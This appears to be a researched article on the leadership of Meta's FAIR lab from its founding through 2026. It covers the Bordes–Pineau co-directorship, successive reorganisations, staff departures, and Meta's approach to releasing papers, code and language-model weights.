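# Antoine Bordes and Joelle Pineau as co-managing directors of Meta's FAIR lab

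## How FAIR was run under two managing directors

FAIR is the fundamental AI research lab of Meta, which was called Facebook until October 2021. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, and Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University, founded the lab in late 2013 as Facebook AI Research. Antoine Bordes and Joelle Pineau managed it as co-managing directors from about 2020 until early 2023. Bordes had been running its Paris lab, and Pineau had started its Montreal lab in 2017. LeCun worked alongside them as chief AI scientist, and Jérôme Pesenti, a vice president of AI, ranked above all three until June 2022.

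Before joining Facebook in 2014, Bordes took a doctorate in machine learning in Paris, worked for CNRS, the French national research organisation, and was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Montreal in the lab of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. He researched question answering and dialogue systems, according to XPRIZE's *Antoine Bordes*, a short biography from his time as manager of the Paris lab. Pineau came from robotics. She took her doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and became a professor at McGill University in Montreal. According to Meta's *Joelle Pineau*, she studies planning and learning in "partially observable" domains, where a machine has to act without seeing everything relevant to its choice. Facebook named her head of the Montreal lab in September 2017, at an event that Prime Minister Justin Trudeau attended, according to McGill University's *Professor Pineau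 to head Facebook's AI lab* (2017).

### From LeCun to Pesenti

At first the lab had one director, Yann LeCun. In an interview for TNW's *How Facebook’s Yann LeCun is charting a path to human-level artificial intelligence* (2020), he recalled having "somewhat of a carte blanche" to organise it as he thought best. Pineau, writing for Meta (2023) on the lab's tenth anniversary, described Zuckerberg travelling to NeurIPS, the main machine learning conference, to persuade researchers to join.

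The early teams worked in New York and in Menlo Park, California, where Facebook has its headquarters. Facebook added a Paris team in June 2015 (Facebook, 2015). LeCun told TNW that London had been the first choice for a European lab, but DeepMind was already established there and he thought it "a more difficult turf to enter". He saw essentially no ambitious AI research lab to compete with in continental Europe. In *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say*, the Fortune reporter Goldman (2025) lists London among the original sites, which is hard to reconcile with LeCun's account. FAIR later added smaller labs in Seattle, Pittsburgh, Tel Aviv and Montreal.

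By January 2018 FAIR had six locations and about a hundred staff. LeCun set their research goals, managed them, and acted as the company's public advocate for AI. Facebook then split the job. Pesenti, a former IBM executive who had then run the start-up BenevolentTech, took over day-to-day operations, Quartz reported, while LeCun kept control of research direction under the new title of chief AI scientist. Pesenti also took charge of Applied Machine Learning, the group that put AI into products such as the News Feed. He reported to the chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, and LeCun and the head of the applied group, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, reported to him.

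LeCun explained that Schroepfer had been overseeing both AI groups directly and no longer had the time, and that Facebook needed one person to look after all of its AI, from research to products. He also said his own strength was setting goals and working with researchers on new techniques. As for managing a hundred people, he was "quite happy to hand that over." LeCun took part in the search that led to Pesenti and kept the work he said he was good at, though he did drop a level in the hierarchy, and Quartz presented the change as Facebook replacing its founding director.

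FAIR later had several leaders at once, most likely because the 2018 split had made direction and management separate jobs. Pesenti's job covered far more than FAIR, so someone still had to run the lab.

### Sites and part-time professors

The lab was also getting harder to run. In January 2018 Facebook planned to double the Paris team to 60 researchers and increase its doctoral students from ten to 40. In July LeCun, writing for Facebook, announced a new lab in Pittsburgh and senior recruits at three other sites. All the recruits kept a university post.

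| Site | Researcher | Field | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Park | Jitendra Malik | Computer vision | UC Berkeley |
| Pittsburgh | Jessica Hodgins | Computer graphics, animation, robotics | Carnegie Mellon |
| Pittsburgh | Abhinav Gupta | Visual and robot learning, reasoning | Carnegie Mellon |
| Seattle | Luke Zettlemoyer | Natural language processing | University of Washington |
| London | Andrea Vedaldi | Computer vision | Oxford |

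Of the five, only Malik and Hodgins joined to lead a site. LeCun introduced the other three as researchers joining a site. London also gained the team behind Bloomsbury AI, a natural-language start-up.

Dual posts in industry and academia were common at FAIR. LeCun and Rob Fergus, who would take over the lab in 2025, also worked at New York University; Devi Parikh and Dhruv Batra at Georgia Tech; Pascal Vincent at the Université de Montréal; Iasonas Kokkinos at University College London; and Lior Wolf at Tel Aviv University. LeCun compared the model to professors of medicine or law who also practise. Facebook funded the arrangement by giving millions of dollars to the universities it hired from and supporting doctoral students. Pineau also remained a professor while she was co-managing director. Elevate's speaker biography, *Joelle Pineau*, lists her in both roles.

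The names of site heads are much scarcer for the years of the joint directorship. Speakers at Facebook's online event for the Paris lab's sixth anniversary in June 2021 included Gabriel Synnaeve of FAIR Paris on understanding images through text, Maximilian Nickel of New York on forecasting the spread of COVID-19, and Carole-Jean Wu of Boston on the energy that computing uses. The programme lists them as research scientists and does not identify the head of any site. Goldman identifies one research director from the end of the period, Armand Joulin, who left for Apple in 2023. It is unclear whether Malik and Hodgins still led their labs in 2020 or 2022.

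### When the joint directorship began

Facebook does not appear to have announced the appointment, so its date has to be inferred from biographies. The most useful is AI-Pulse's *Antoine Bordes* (2025), a conference page that credits him with nine years at FAIR, the last three as co-managing director. His term ended in early 2023. Helsing (2023), a European defence company, announced on 15 March of that year that Bordes was joining it, and Pineau led FAIR from early 2023, according to a Bloomberg report in South China Morning Post, *Meta’s AI research chief to exit, jolting US$65 billion investment drive*. Counting back three years puts the appointment in early 2020, though this could be off by some months because people round such figures.

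In a July 2019 interview, *Companies Must Invest in Research Unrelated to Their Product, Says Facebook Exec*, Calcalist still described Bordes as Facebook's "director of artificial intelligence research" and did not mention a shared post. A newspaper's version of a job title is weak evidence, but it supports the same conclusion. Bordes argued in the interview that companies which fund only product-related research miss new opportunities, a view that would have made him a good candidate for the job.

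Pineau's biographies do little to date the shared title. OpenUM's *Joelle Pineau* and the Elevate page both call her co-managing director of Facebook AI Research, a name the lab stopped using in June 2022. The OpenUM biography mentions an award she received in 2019, so it is no older than that. Her Meta staff page doesn't help, because it still carried the shared title when its list of her publications had reached March 2024, a year after Bordes had left.

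A start date of about 2020 for the shared directorship is reasonable but not secure, because Facebook billed Bordes at the June 2021 event as "Co-Director of FAIR Accel", without explaining what Accel was. It may have been a division of the lab, in which case his shared title may have covered only part of FAIR at that point, or he may have held two titles at once. By June 2022 Meta was naming Bordes, Pineau and LeCun together as the leadership of the whole lab. If the 2020 date is right, the arrangement began roughly two years into Pesenti's time and outlasted him by nine months.

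### Who decided what

LeCun gave the clearest description of the division of labour when the company reorganised in June 2022. According to Techlife's *Meta AI's Strategic Transformation*, Pineau and Bordes managed the actual work, while LeCun led the lab jointly with them and helped with strategy. Techlife's text reads like a machine translation, so its exact wording is unreliable, but the substance agrees with the 2018 arrangement. The two managing directors were now doing at lab level what Pesenti had taken over from LeCun.

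LeCun controlled FAIR's scientific direction only loosely. In his 2018 post he wrote that its researchers had "the freedom to control their own agenda", and former staff remember it that way too. One who left in 2021, and so worked there under Bordes and Pineau if the 2020 date holds, told Goldman that "you could pitch a project to your manager and just do it", whether in robotics, vision or speech. In the June 2021 programme, LeCun spoke about self-supervised learning, his preferred route to human-level AI, in which a system learns from raw data without human labels. Priya Goyal, an engineer in New York, followed with a large vision model trained in that way. That same afternoon, other FAIR researchers presented work on drug combinations, on simplifying French text for people with learning disabilities, and on robots that tidy a house. Given that range, LeCun probably didn't assign projects.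 He seems to have steered mostly by argument and by whom he hired.

Good evidence about hiring exists only for the years before the joint directorship. LeCun chose the first researchers with Zuckerberg and announced the 2018 recruits. He argued for publishing openly partly because he thought good scientists would not join a lab that forbade them to talk about their work. There is no record of who approved senior appointments after 2020, but Bordes and Pineau presumably had a large say, since they managed the lab's daily work.

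FAIR's money and computing power came from higher up in the company. Quartz described Zuckerberg as having offered LeCun "a blank check" in 2013, and from 2018 FAIR reported through Pesenti to the chief technology officer. It is unknown how much of the budget the two managing directors could reallocate on their own authority, or how much of the computing power, which determines what an AI lab can attempt. Meta told Goldman in 2025 that it does not comment on how it allocates computing power. The choice of sites was largely settled before Bordes and Pineau took over.

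The biggest gap in the record is how Bordes and Pineau divided the work. The obvious guess is a split by geography, with Bordes running Europe from Paris and Pineau running North America from Montreal. Bordes did open the Paris anniversary event, which fits that guess, but Helsing credited him with leading teams "across the United States and Europe", which counts against it. They may also have divided the work by subject, given his background in language and hers in robotics and planning, but there is no evidence that they did.

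The two also may not have ranked equally. Meta's page lists Pineau as both vice president of AI research and co-managing director, whereas Helsing introduced Bordes as a former director. She may have become vice president after he left, but Meta's actions in June 2022 set her apart from him while both were still in the job.

### The reorganisation of June 2022

By 2022 Pesenti's organisation, now called Meta AI, held FAIR together with several applied teams. On 2 June Andrew Bosworth, who had succeeded Schroepfer as chief technology officer, announced in a post for Meta (2022) that the company was breaking it up:

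- Responsible AI, which worked on problems such as bias in the company's models, joined the Social Impact team.
- AI for Product, which handled recommendations, advertising, commerce and the protection of users, joined product engineering.
- AI4AR, which built AI for augmented reality, joined the extended-reality team in Reality Labs, Meta's virtual and augmented reality division.
- FAIR became a "pillar" of Reality Labs Research, the division's research arm under Michael Abrash.

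Bosworth mentioned another team, AI Platform, without saying where it would go. Product groups received AI teams on the condition that they spend on advancing the technology as well as on keeping existing systems running. Pesenti had drawn up the plan himself. It left him without an organisation to run, and he departed mid-month.

Bosworth's reason for decentralising was that a central AI group had trouble getting its work into products. He wrote that centralisation had given Meta "leverage in some areas" but had made deep integration difficult, and that such structures reach their limits "when the last mile proves to be too far for downstream teams". *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explained that a central team helps a company share what it learns and set common standards while a technology is new. As the technology matures, business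 units can hire experienced people and manage it themselves. Microsoft and Google had already moved some AI teams closer to their products.

This is a sensible argument about recommendation systems and advertising. It does much less to explain the treatment of FAIR, whose "mission and charter" Bosworth said would not change. A lab that works on fundamental questions has no last mile of that sort, and even if it did, a headset division would not reach most of Meta's users. Bosworth and Abrash made a better case in Meta's *Celebrating 10 Years of AI Innovation + the Future of AR/VR*, published late in 2023. They argued that augmented reality glasses would need an assistant that understands what the wearer sees and is trying to do. Abrash said his plan for such an assistant had always contained a box reading "And then a miracle occurs", that large language models had turned out to be the miracle,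 and that FAIR was the ideal team to develop them further. But they made this case in hindsight, after ChatGPT had succeeded, and Meta moved FAIR out of Reality Labs again in January 2024.

Some of the changes to FAIR itself were cosmetic. The name "Facebook" had become awkward, so the acronym now stood for Fundamental AI Research, according to The Decoder's *Meta AI research becomes part of Metaverse's Reality Labs division*. Losing the applied teams that had worked alongside it in Meta AI was more serious. LeCun pointed out, in comments published by Techlife, that those teams had turned many of FAIR's results into technology the company could deploy. They were now spread among the product groups, so a FAIR researcher with a useful result had to find a team elsewhere in the company to take it on.

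Pineau's new assignment was partly a response to this. Bosworth put her in charge of a cross-functional AI leadership team whose task was to "evaluate our progress in AI across the entire company". According to Axios' *Meta reorganization aims to decentralize Facebook's AI efforts*, the AI leads on that team would report to her. The Decoder described the team as steering Meta's AI work as well as assessing it, but Bosworth's post gives it no budget and no power to overrule a product group. The assignment gave Pineau a role outside FAIR that Bordes did not have. It is unknown whether he took on more of the lab's daily management as a result.

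The main objection to moving FAIR into Reality Labs is that it drove researchers away. Goldman, who calls the move a "seeming demotion", writes that it prompted many to leave, but she gives no figure and names nobody who left for that reason. The departures she documents best came a year later, when researchers behind Meta's Llama language models left because of a fight over computing power. Not all of her interviewees regretted that FAIR moved closer to products. Erik Meijer, an engineer whose team Meta laid off in 2022, told her he had never been a fan of separate research divisions and thought industrial labs should work closely with product teams.

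Some people probably left FAIR because of the move. The lab had recruited them on the promise that they could work much as they would in a university, and it now belonged to a division with more than 17,000 employees and a hardware business to build. It is impossible to tell from Goldman's account how many left because of the move rather than for better offers in a competitive market. Bordes stayed for nine more months before he went to Helsing, and Meta then kept Pineau as the lab's only managing director.

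## Pineau's sole leadership and the handover to Rob Fergus

Pineau was FAIR's only head from early 2023 until 30 May 2025. Some accounts make her tenure longer, such as a photo caption in Goldman's article that says she had led FAIR since 2017, although the article itself says she had led it for two years. She joined the company and started the Montreal lab in 2017. The Associated Press report in Fortune, *Meta AI research division boss, face of company’s ‘open-source’ approach* (2025), also says she became director of the whole lab in 2023.

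By the end of Pineau's time there, FAIR had around 1,000 employees, according to a Financial Times figure that Goldman repeats. That was roughly ten times the number in January 2018. But the lab's role in Meta's AI work had shrunk, mainly because it no longer controlled Llama, the language model that had made it known outside research circles.

### How FAIR built Llama and lost it

FAIR published the first Llama paper in February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Llama is a large language model, which learns to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. According to Goldman, it was the first freely available model that could rival models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and it got Meta "back in the game" when the company seemed far behind. Bordes didn't join Helsing until March, so FAIR presumably did most of the work while he and Pineau were still running the lab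 together. Llama 2 followed in July 2023, when Pineau was running the lab alone.

By then the people who had built Llama were leaving. Meta had been developing two language models at once, and the two teams fought over computing power. Goldman, drawing on a report in The Information, writes that many of the Llama researchers left over this fight. Maginative's *Meta AI's Internal Struggle Over Resources and Talent Retention* identifies the rival model as OPT and describes a rift between American and Paris teams that led people on both sides to leave. Meta eventually scrapped OPT and put members of both teams to work on Llama 2. Two of the Llama researchers who left founded Mistral AI, a French start-up worth $6 billion by April 2025.

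Reports vary on how many of the 14 Llama authors left, probably because reporters counted at different times. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal finding that six had left or were about to. Goldman reports that more than half left within six months of the paper. In *Will Meta's Retention Issues Put Its Llama AI in Jeopardy?*, Johnivan (2025) repeats a Business Insider count that 11 had left by May 2025.

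The OPT paper had 19 authors, and the Wall Street Journal also found that eight of them had left, or 42%, against 43% for Llama. Researchers on the winning and losing sides left at about the same rate, so the dispute can't be the whole explanation. Anyone who had trained a large language model in 2023 could expect good offers from rivals and investors, and some of these researchers would probably have left anyway.

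Meta had meanwhile set up a separate group to put generative AI into all of its products. The Decoder reports that the group received more than 2,000 internal applications and was part of a wider shift of resources from research to products. It became GenAI, under vice president Ahmad Al-Dahle. Goldman reports that a GenAI team led by another vice president, Manohar Paluri, took over the Llama work at some point after Llama 2, leaving FAIR "mostly on the sidelines". GenAI later produced Llama 4.

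### The move to Chris Cox in January 2024

In January 2024 Meta moved FAIR out of Andrew Bosworth's Reality Labs and put it alongside GenAI under Chris Cox, the chief product officer. A former FAIR leader described the move to Goldman as a "blow".

The move was less of a merger than Goldman implies by writing that Meta consolidated FAIR and GenAI into a single group. FAIR kept its name and its head, Pineau reported to Cox, and Meta still referred to the two as separate teams in April 2025. The move also had merit, because it put FAIR alongside an applied team, GenAI, for the first time since 2022. Meta told Goldman that this allowed better coordination and faster decisions.

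The arrangement was a problem for FAIR because the generative AI group already had Llama, and both now reported to a boss whose job was products. Former employees told Goldman that FAIR got less computing power than the generative AI teams. That is very likely true, but it isn't necessarily a sign of neglect, because training a flagship language model takes far more computing power than most of what FAIR did. A better test would be whether FAIR's projects had to wait or shrink, but nobody has published figures on that.

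Few of FAIR's area leads from this period are known by name, and most of the managers on record belonged to GenAI. They included Al-Dahle, Paluri and Devi Parikh, who had earlier been one of FAIR's part-time professors. As senior director of generative AI, Parikh led research on generated media and on language models that also handle images. She left in March 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Abhishek Das, a research scientist at FAIR, left around the same time "to build something new". It is unclear who ran FAIR's separate research areas after its research director Armand Joulin left in 2023.

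At the time, Zuckerberg was personally emailing researchers at Google DeepMind to recruit them to Meta. He evidently still wanted top researchers, though that spring's recruiting was part of a contest over generative AI.

### Pineau's resignation

Pineau announced on Tuesday 1 April 2025 that she would leave after eight years at the company. She told colleagues, and then the public, that with the race for AI accelerating and Meta preparing for its next chapter, it was "time to create space for others to pursue the work". She planned to take some time to "observe and reflect", according to South China Morning Post. A few days later she told Goldman that the time was "simply right for me personally", and that she remained very enthusiastic about Meta's AI strategy. (She later joined the AI company Cohere.)

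These statements explain little about why Pineau left, and the timing made people suspicious. Meta released Llama 4 that same weekend, and researchers criticised the release as rushed and opaque, with test scores that might have been inflated. The company was also about to hold LlamaCon, its first conference for Llama developers, on 29 April. But Llama 4 was GenAI's model, and the public still associated Pineau with a model she no longer ran. South China Morning Post listed Llama among the things her group oversaw, which was no longer true, and the Associated Press called her the face of Meta's open approach to models such as Llama. There is no evidence that she left because of Llama 4. Losing Llama, or the lab's standing in general, may have contributed, but she doesn't give either reason in these statements.

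Pineau did not name a successor. She, Cox and LeCun began looking for one, and LeCun led the lab temporarily while Meta searched outside the company.

### "Dying a slow death"

Goldman spoke to seven former Meta employees in the week after the announcement, several of them from FAIR. One said that the lab had been "dying a slow death", and others agreed. They complained that Meta had stopped backing exploratory research, which is done without a product in mind. One researcher, who left in 2023 to found a start-up, remembered FAIR "at its peak circa 2019" as a very special place and thought Zuckerberg "clearly values GenAI over FAIR at this point". Goldman counted at least eight top researchers who had left in the previous year.

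LeCun replied by email that this was "most definitely not the death of FAIR" and called it "a new beginning". He argued that having a separate product group was good for the lab, because FAIR could leave generative AI to GenAI and go back to advanced machine intelligence, or AMI. This was his name for systems that understand the world, reason, plan and learn as efficiently as animals and humans do. Pineau said exploratory research and FAIR as a distinct organisation still had strong support. Meta said its strategy would not change, though it added that FAIR's long-term goals would "ultimately allow us to build our best products".

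Some former employees were more relaxed about it, or even pleased. William Falcon, who did part of his doctoral research at FAIR in 2019 and now runs Lightning AI, called those years a "honeymoon period" and the return to products a "natural evolution". Erik Meijer, the engineer who dislikes separate research divisions, said it would be great if FAIR disappeared. He would rather companies gave money to universities without conditions. Another former researcher expected the lab to survive because such things go in cycles, and companies keep a research team for the next time they need new ideas.

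Neither side was neutral. People who have left a lab are more likely than those who stayed to think it has declined, and seven is a small number out of a thousand. LeCun, Pineau and Meta all had reasons to reassure staff and recruits during a search for a new director. The verifiable facts favour the former employees: Llama had gone to another group, most of its authors had left, and FAIR reported through the product organisation. LeCun's argument about the lab's future was reasonable, since a lab with no flagship model to ship has more time for long-term questions, but it depended on Meta leaving FAIR alone and continuing to fund it.

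One of the former employees said the same thing was "happening industrywide", and Google had merged its research organisations, DeepMind and Google Brain, into one that concentrated more on its Gemini models. Pineau could hardly have kept FAIR as it was in 2019 by managing it differently.

### Fergus comes back

Meta announced in May 2025 that Rob Fergus, found through an outside search, would take over. Digital Watch's *Meta brings back Robert Fergus to lead AI lab* credits him with helping LeCun found FAIR in 2014, and the encyclopedia entry *Rob Fergus* puts the founding in September 2013. The usual date is December 2013, but both sources place him in the founding group.

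Fergus studied at Cambridge and Oxford and became a professor at New York University, where he co-founded a lab for machine learning, vision and robotics in 2009. In 2013 he and his doctoral student Matthew Zeiler developed ZFNet, a neural network for recognising images. He then spent six years as a research scientist at Facebook and five as a research director at Google DeepMind. Counted back from 2025, those five years imply that he left FAIR in about 2020, around the time Bordes and Pineau took charge. He was therefore away for more or less all of the joint directorship and for Pineau's two years as sole director.

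Fergus's stated aims were general, and it is hard to tell from them what he meant to do differently. On LinkedIn he thanked Pineau and reaffirmed Meta's long-term commitment to AI. Digital Watch reported that his goal was to move FAIR towards "human-level technology experiences", nearly the same phrase Meta had used in its reply to Goldman the month before.

LeCun, still chief AI scientist, remained optimistic. At the VivaTech conference in Paris in June, he said his research team's plan had "always been to reach human intelligence and go beyond it", and that the team now had a clearer idea of how to do so (Fortune, 2025). He avoided a question about a deal Meta was then negotiating with the data-labelling company Scale AI.

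### FAIR inside Meta Superintelligence Labs

That deal changed FAIR's position again within weeks of Fergus's arrival. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang. On 30 June Zuckerberg announced that Wang would be Meta's first chief AI officer and would lead a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). Superintelligence has no agreed definition but usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities at almost everything. According to the memo quoted in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025), MSL would contain "all of our foundations, product, and FAIR teams" and a new lab to build the next generation of models. Goldman pointed out that Wang was not a computer scientist and thought Meta's researchers might not like this. LeCun, who had reported to Cox, now reported to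 Wang.

This was the third time in three years that FAIR's place in the company had changed. In August, Wang divided MSL into four teams, which Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence* describes as follows.

| Team | Head | Work |
|---|---|---|
| TBD Lab | Alexandr Wang | Large language models, including Llama |
| FAIR | Rob Fergus | Long-term research and basic science |
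| Products and applied research | Nat Friedman | Building models and research into consumer products |
| MSL Infra | Aparna Ramani | Computing infrastructure |

Wang also dissolved AGI Foundations, a group led by Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel. Al-Dahle's organisation had taken Llama from FAIR about two years earlier, and Llama now moved to TBD Lab. Goldman (2025) reports in *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’* that Shengjia Zhao, a former OpenAI researcher, became chief scientist and would lead research. LeCun kept the title of chief AI scientist, so two people at Meta now had nearly the same title, and Zhao was closer to the main models.

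On paper, FAIR came through the August division well, keeping the same head and purpose and ranking equally with the other three teams. But Wang's memo also made it "an innovation engine for MSL", which would try to build many of FAIR's ideas into the large training runs at TBD Lab, according to *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*. The American Bazaar saw this as a more active role than before, since FAIR had given its researchers something like academic independence and had passed relatively little on to the rest of Meta's AI division. That understates FAIR's earlier contribution, since Llama came out of FAIR. Still, the new role is hard to reconcile with LeCun's expectation in April that FAIR would be free of the language-model business, because four months later Wang wanted it to supply ideas to the team running that business.

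This could appeal to a researcher, because an idea that works in a small experiment may fail at scale, and TBD Lab had the computing power to find out. But TBD Lab would choose which ideas to try, and would naturally prefer those that improve a language model.

The August division brought no layoffs, but in October Meta cut about 600 jobs across MSL. *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor* (Smith, 2025) reports the total but not how many of those jobs were at FAIR, so it is hard to know what share of its staff the lab lost.

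### LeCun leaves

On 11 November 2025 the Financial Times reported that LeCun had told colleagues he would leave within months to start his own company. Smith attributes his decision to a disagreement about how to reach human-level AI. Zuckerberg had turned to releasing language models and products quickly, especially after Llama 4 disappointed. LeCun thought that language models would never reason and plan as people do. He wanted to work on world models, which learn from video and spatial data how their surroundings behave and can predict the results of an action. He estimated that these might take about a decade to mature.

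The change of boss probably mattered too. LeCun, who had founded the lab with Zuckerberg, ended up reporting to an executive less than half his age who was in charge of language models, an approach LeCun didn't believe in. But he had held that view for years while Meta built them, so the disagreement alone doesn't explain why he left when he did. The reorganisation and the October cuts explain the timing better.

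His company, AMI Labs, has the same initials as the goal he had set for FAIR. After he left, none of the three people Meta had named as FAIR's leadership in June 2022 still worked there.

### Who runs FAIR in late 2026

Fergus almost certainly still leads FAIR. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*, from June 2026, calls him the head of the lab, as does AI Engineer's company profile *FAIR, Meta*, whose editors last checked their sources on 28 August. There is no sign that Meta has replaced him since.

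Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, joined Meta in June 2026 as a vice president of AI research, but the Axios report shows that she had not taken over FAIR as of that month. A reader could easily think she had, because Pineau had held the same title and *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (Hale, 2026) introduced Song as Meta's new research chief. Meta had hired Song together with Bo Li and Sanmi Koyejo, her co-founders at Virtue AI, a start-up that makes security tools for AI systems. Song and Li were to report to Friedman, who ran products and applied research, and only Koyejo was to report to Fergus.

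The arrangement lasted little more than three months. On 2 October a Meta spokesman told Gold (2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*) that the company was letting go of the employees it had hired from the start-up because of clashing work styles. *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* (전, 2026), a Korean report on the dismissals, lists Song, Li and Koyejo among the June recruits. Neither Gold nor 전 says explicitly that Song has left, but it would be odd if she had stayed. If Koyejo also left, Fergus lost a senior AI security recruit soon after gaining one.

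FAIR's best-known recent work is about seeing, hearing and acting. AI Engineer lists three main lines:

- Segment Anything (SAM) picks out objects in images and video. A fashion app called Alta Daily uses it to remove the backgrounds from photographs of clothes, and had processed more than 20 million images with it by 2026.
- SAM Audio isolates one sound from a recording. The user can describe the sound in words, point to its source in a video or mark when it occurs.
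- V-JEPA 2 learns from video to predict what will happen next. A version with a limited amount of robot data can also plan actions, and researchers used it to make robot arms pick up and place objects without training for that particular task.

None of these is a large language model, and V-JEPA 2 is close to what LeCun says he left to pursue. Meta still promotes this kind of work. In July 2026 it published *Reimagining Independence*, on how the University of Pittsburgh uses Meta's models in robots that assist people with disabilities. Fergus also continues to publish, and ML Anthology's *Fergus, Rob* lists two of his papers at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. LeCun co-authored one of them, on how AI systems perceive space in video.

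## How FAIR released papers, code and models

FAIR was known for openness, but the word meant different practices at different times. A lab can release six things with an AI model: the paper that explains the method, the code that trains or runs it, the weights (the numbers the model learned), the training data, records of how the training went, and a licence stating what others may do with the rest. Three common terms require different combinations of these.

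- Open science calls for the paper, the code and the data, plus anything else that other researchers need to check the work. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, describe it as making all of this "publicly available and easily accessible over the long-term".
- Open weights means only that people can download the weights. The lab may still keep the data secret or forbid commercial use.
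- Open source depends heavily on the licence. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that maintains the usual definition, requires free redistribution, access to the source code and the right to modify it. Its separate definition for AI, from October 2024, requires the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system. Anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose.

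### The NeurIPS reproducibility programme

Before she co-managed FAIR, Pineau was working on the problem that researchers in her field often could not reproduce published results. Pineau and colleagues cite a study of 255 machine learning papers in which outsiders replicated 63.5% of the results. The figure was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to help, but a gap that large suggests that many papers left out something essential.

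In 2019 the NeurIPS conference ran a programme that tried three remedies. The programme was not FAIR policy, although Pineau led the paper about it.

The first was a code policy. NeurIPS expected researchers whose accepted papers presented a new algorithm to publish their code by the deadline for the final version, but did not require it. They could leave out confidential data or proprietary libraries if they explained why. The second was a checklist, which every author had to fill in on submission and again for the final version. It covered, among other things, how the authors had collected their data, which settings they had tried, how many times they had run each experiment and what computers they had used. The third was a challenge in which volunteers, many of them students on university courses, tried to reproduce accepted papers and published reports on their attempts. Participants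 from 73 institutions took on 173 papers, up from 90 at a similar event earlier that year.

The clearest change was in how many accepted papers came with code. ICML, in the table below, is another large machine learning conference.

| Conference | Policy on code | Papers with code at submission | Papers with code in final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | Authors may submit it | No figure | Under 50% |
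| ICML 2019 | Authors "highly" encouraged to submit it | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Expected for new algorithms | 40% | 74.4% |

The new policy probably explains only part of the rise at NeurIPS. ICML, which only encouraged code sharing, reached 67% in the same year, so the practice was already spreading. The submission figure is also based on authors' own reports, and reviewers confirmed the code for only 71.5% of the submissions that supposedly included it.

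Pineau and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of an effect on the papers' quality. Reviewers recorded 5,298 cases in which a submission came with code. They looked at the code in 2,255 of them and found it useful in 1,315. About a third of reviewers found the checklist answers useful. Oddly, in 36% of submissions, authors marked error bars, which show how much a result varies, as not applicable to their work.

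Some researchers had objected to the code policy, arguing that certain experiments need too much computing power for anyone to rerun. Pineau and colleagues replied that other teams had reproduced two famous experiments of this kind within months. Large language models made the objection much stronger. Few universities could afford to train one even with the code, so outsiders who wanted to study such a model needed the weights.

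### Four language models

Meta released four large language models between May 2022 and July 2023, each on different terms.

| Model | What Meta released | Who could get the weights | Licence | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, May 2022 | Paper, training code, weights, logbook | Researchers who applied; smaller versions were open to all | Non-commercial | Praise from researchers |
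| Galactica, November 2022 | Paper, code to run it, weights, public demo | Anyone | Non-commercial | Meta withdrew the demo after three days |
| LLaMA, February 2023 | Paper, code to run it, weights | Researchers who applied | Non-commercial research | The weights leaked in about a week |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Paper, code to run it, weights | Anyone who accepted the licence | Commercial use allowed, with restrictions | Wide use, and a dispute over the term "open source" |

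OPT came closest to open science. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) set out to match GPT-3, the OpenAI model that outsiders could use only through a paid service. They published the code used to train the model on 992 graphics processors, and a logbook of problems during training, including hardware failures that led to at least 35 manual restarts. They also reported that OPT-175B produced toxic text more often than GPT-3, and called the technology "premature for commercial deployment". They chose a non-commercial licence so that researchers could measure the model's limitations before companies built on it.

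Emily Bender, a linguist and frequent critic of language models, applauded Meta's transparency in an MIT Technology Review article, quoted in part in Martin's forum post *Meta has built a massive new language AI*. Sameer Singh, a computer scientist at UC Irvine, thought the notes and logbooks might be more useful than the model itself, according to the university's *Meta’s Challenge to OpenAI*. He also favoured commercial access to at least the smaller versions.

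In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) trained a model of the same name on 48 million papers, along with textbooks, protein sequences and other scientific material, and presented it as a new way to get at scientific knowledge. Within days, people using the public demo had produced fluent but false science with invented references. The paper contained warnings of this. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the largest version picked the true answer only 26% of the time, and Taylor and colleagues wrote that production use would need some way to verify the model's output. Meta took the demo down less than two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but left the weights online, so anyone with the hardware could still generate the same false papers. The withdrawal therefore did more to stop the bad publicity than to prevent misuse. LeCun had often seen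 Meta hold back technology for fear of legal risk and public backlash, according to Fast Company Middle East.

With LLaMA, Meta went back to vetting applicants. GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up* reports that some people worried before the release that foreign adversaries could exploit the model, and that Zuckerberg sided with LeCun, who wanted to release it. Shortly after the release, in early March 2023, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan as a file that anyone could download. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) had shown that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests and could run on a single graphics processor, so the leak mattered more than a leak of the much larger OPT-175B would have. Hobbyists soon had LLaMA running on laptops. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risks.

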